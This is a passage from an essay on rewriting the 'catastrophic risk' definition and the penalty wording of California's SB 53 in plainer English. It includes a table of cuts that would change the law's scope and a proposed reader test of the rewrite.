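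The Act's wording may have contributed to the first mistake. The words "or serious injury to" interrupt the phrase "the death of more than 50 people", so a hurried reader can skip them and the sentence still makes sense. "Kill or seriously injure more than 50 people" would be harder to misread in this way. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has tested the two versions.

Plainer wording would not help someone who copies a penalty from an old draft. California's Legislative Counsel already writes a digest of each bill, and could add a short list of the main numbers and who they apply to. If the list marked any numbers that had changed since the previous version, a journalist could check a summary against it in a minute.

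### A plain version of "catastrophic risk"

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk takes about 60 words to reach its list of dangerous acts. A plainer version could separate the conditions:

> A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that meets all three conditions ...

("Foundation model" is the Act's term for a general-purpose AI model of any size.)

This version is not much shorter, because the definition has many conditions and each one affects some case. Several tempting cuts would change the law:

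| Tempting cut | Case that would change |
|---|---|
| Replace "materially contribute to" with "cause" | A terrorist makes a weapon with a model's help, and a court decides that only the terrorist caused the deaths |
| Remove "from a single incident" | Sixty unrelated accidents kill one person each |
| Remove the words about human oversight | A criminal directs every step of a model's $2 billion cyberattack |
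| Remove the exception for public information | A model repeats instructions that are already in a library book |

Keeping the last exception is safer, even though it looks redundant because the first condition already requires a material contribution. A court might take its removal as a sign that the Legislature wanted to cover more.

The rewrite keeps every condition in the original but settles one ambiguity. The enacted text lists deaths and injuries, then property damage "arising from a single incident" in which a model does one of the listed things. The phrase beginning "arising from" could apply to both kinds of harm or only to property damage, the same kind of ambiguity as in the autodialler definition. If it applied only to property damage, a risk of 51 deaths would count whatever the model did. The Legislature almost certainly didn't intend that, since the list of weapons, violent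 crimes and loss of control would then have no bearing on deaths. The rewrite therefore applies the phrase to both kinds of harm.

The Legislature could test the two versions by asking readers of each whether the definition covers a few invented events. If about half the readers of the original answered a question correctly, detecting an improvement of 10 percentage points would take roughly 400 readers per version. A good result would show that people understand the rewrite better, but not that a judge would interpret it the same way. If the Legislature adopted the rewrite as an amendment, a lawyer could argue that the new words changed the meaning. The amendment should therefore state that it clarifies the definition without changing its scope, and that the single-incident condition has always applied to both kinds of harm.
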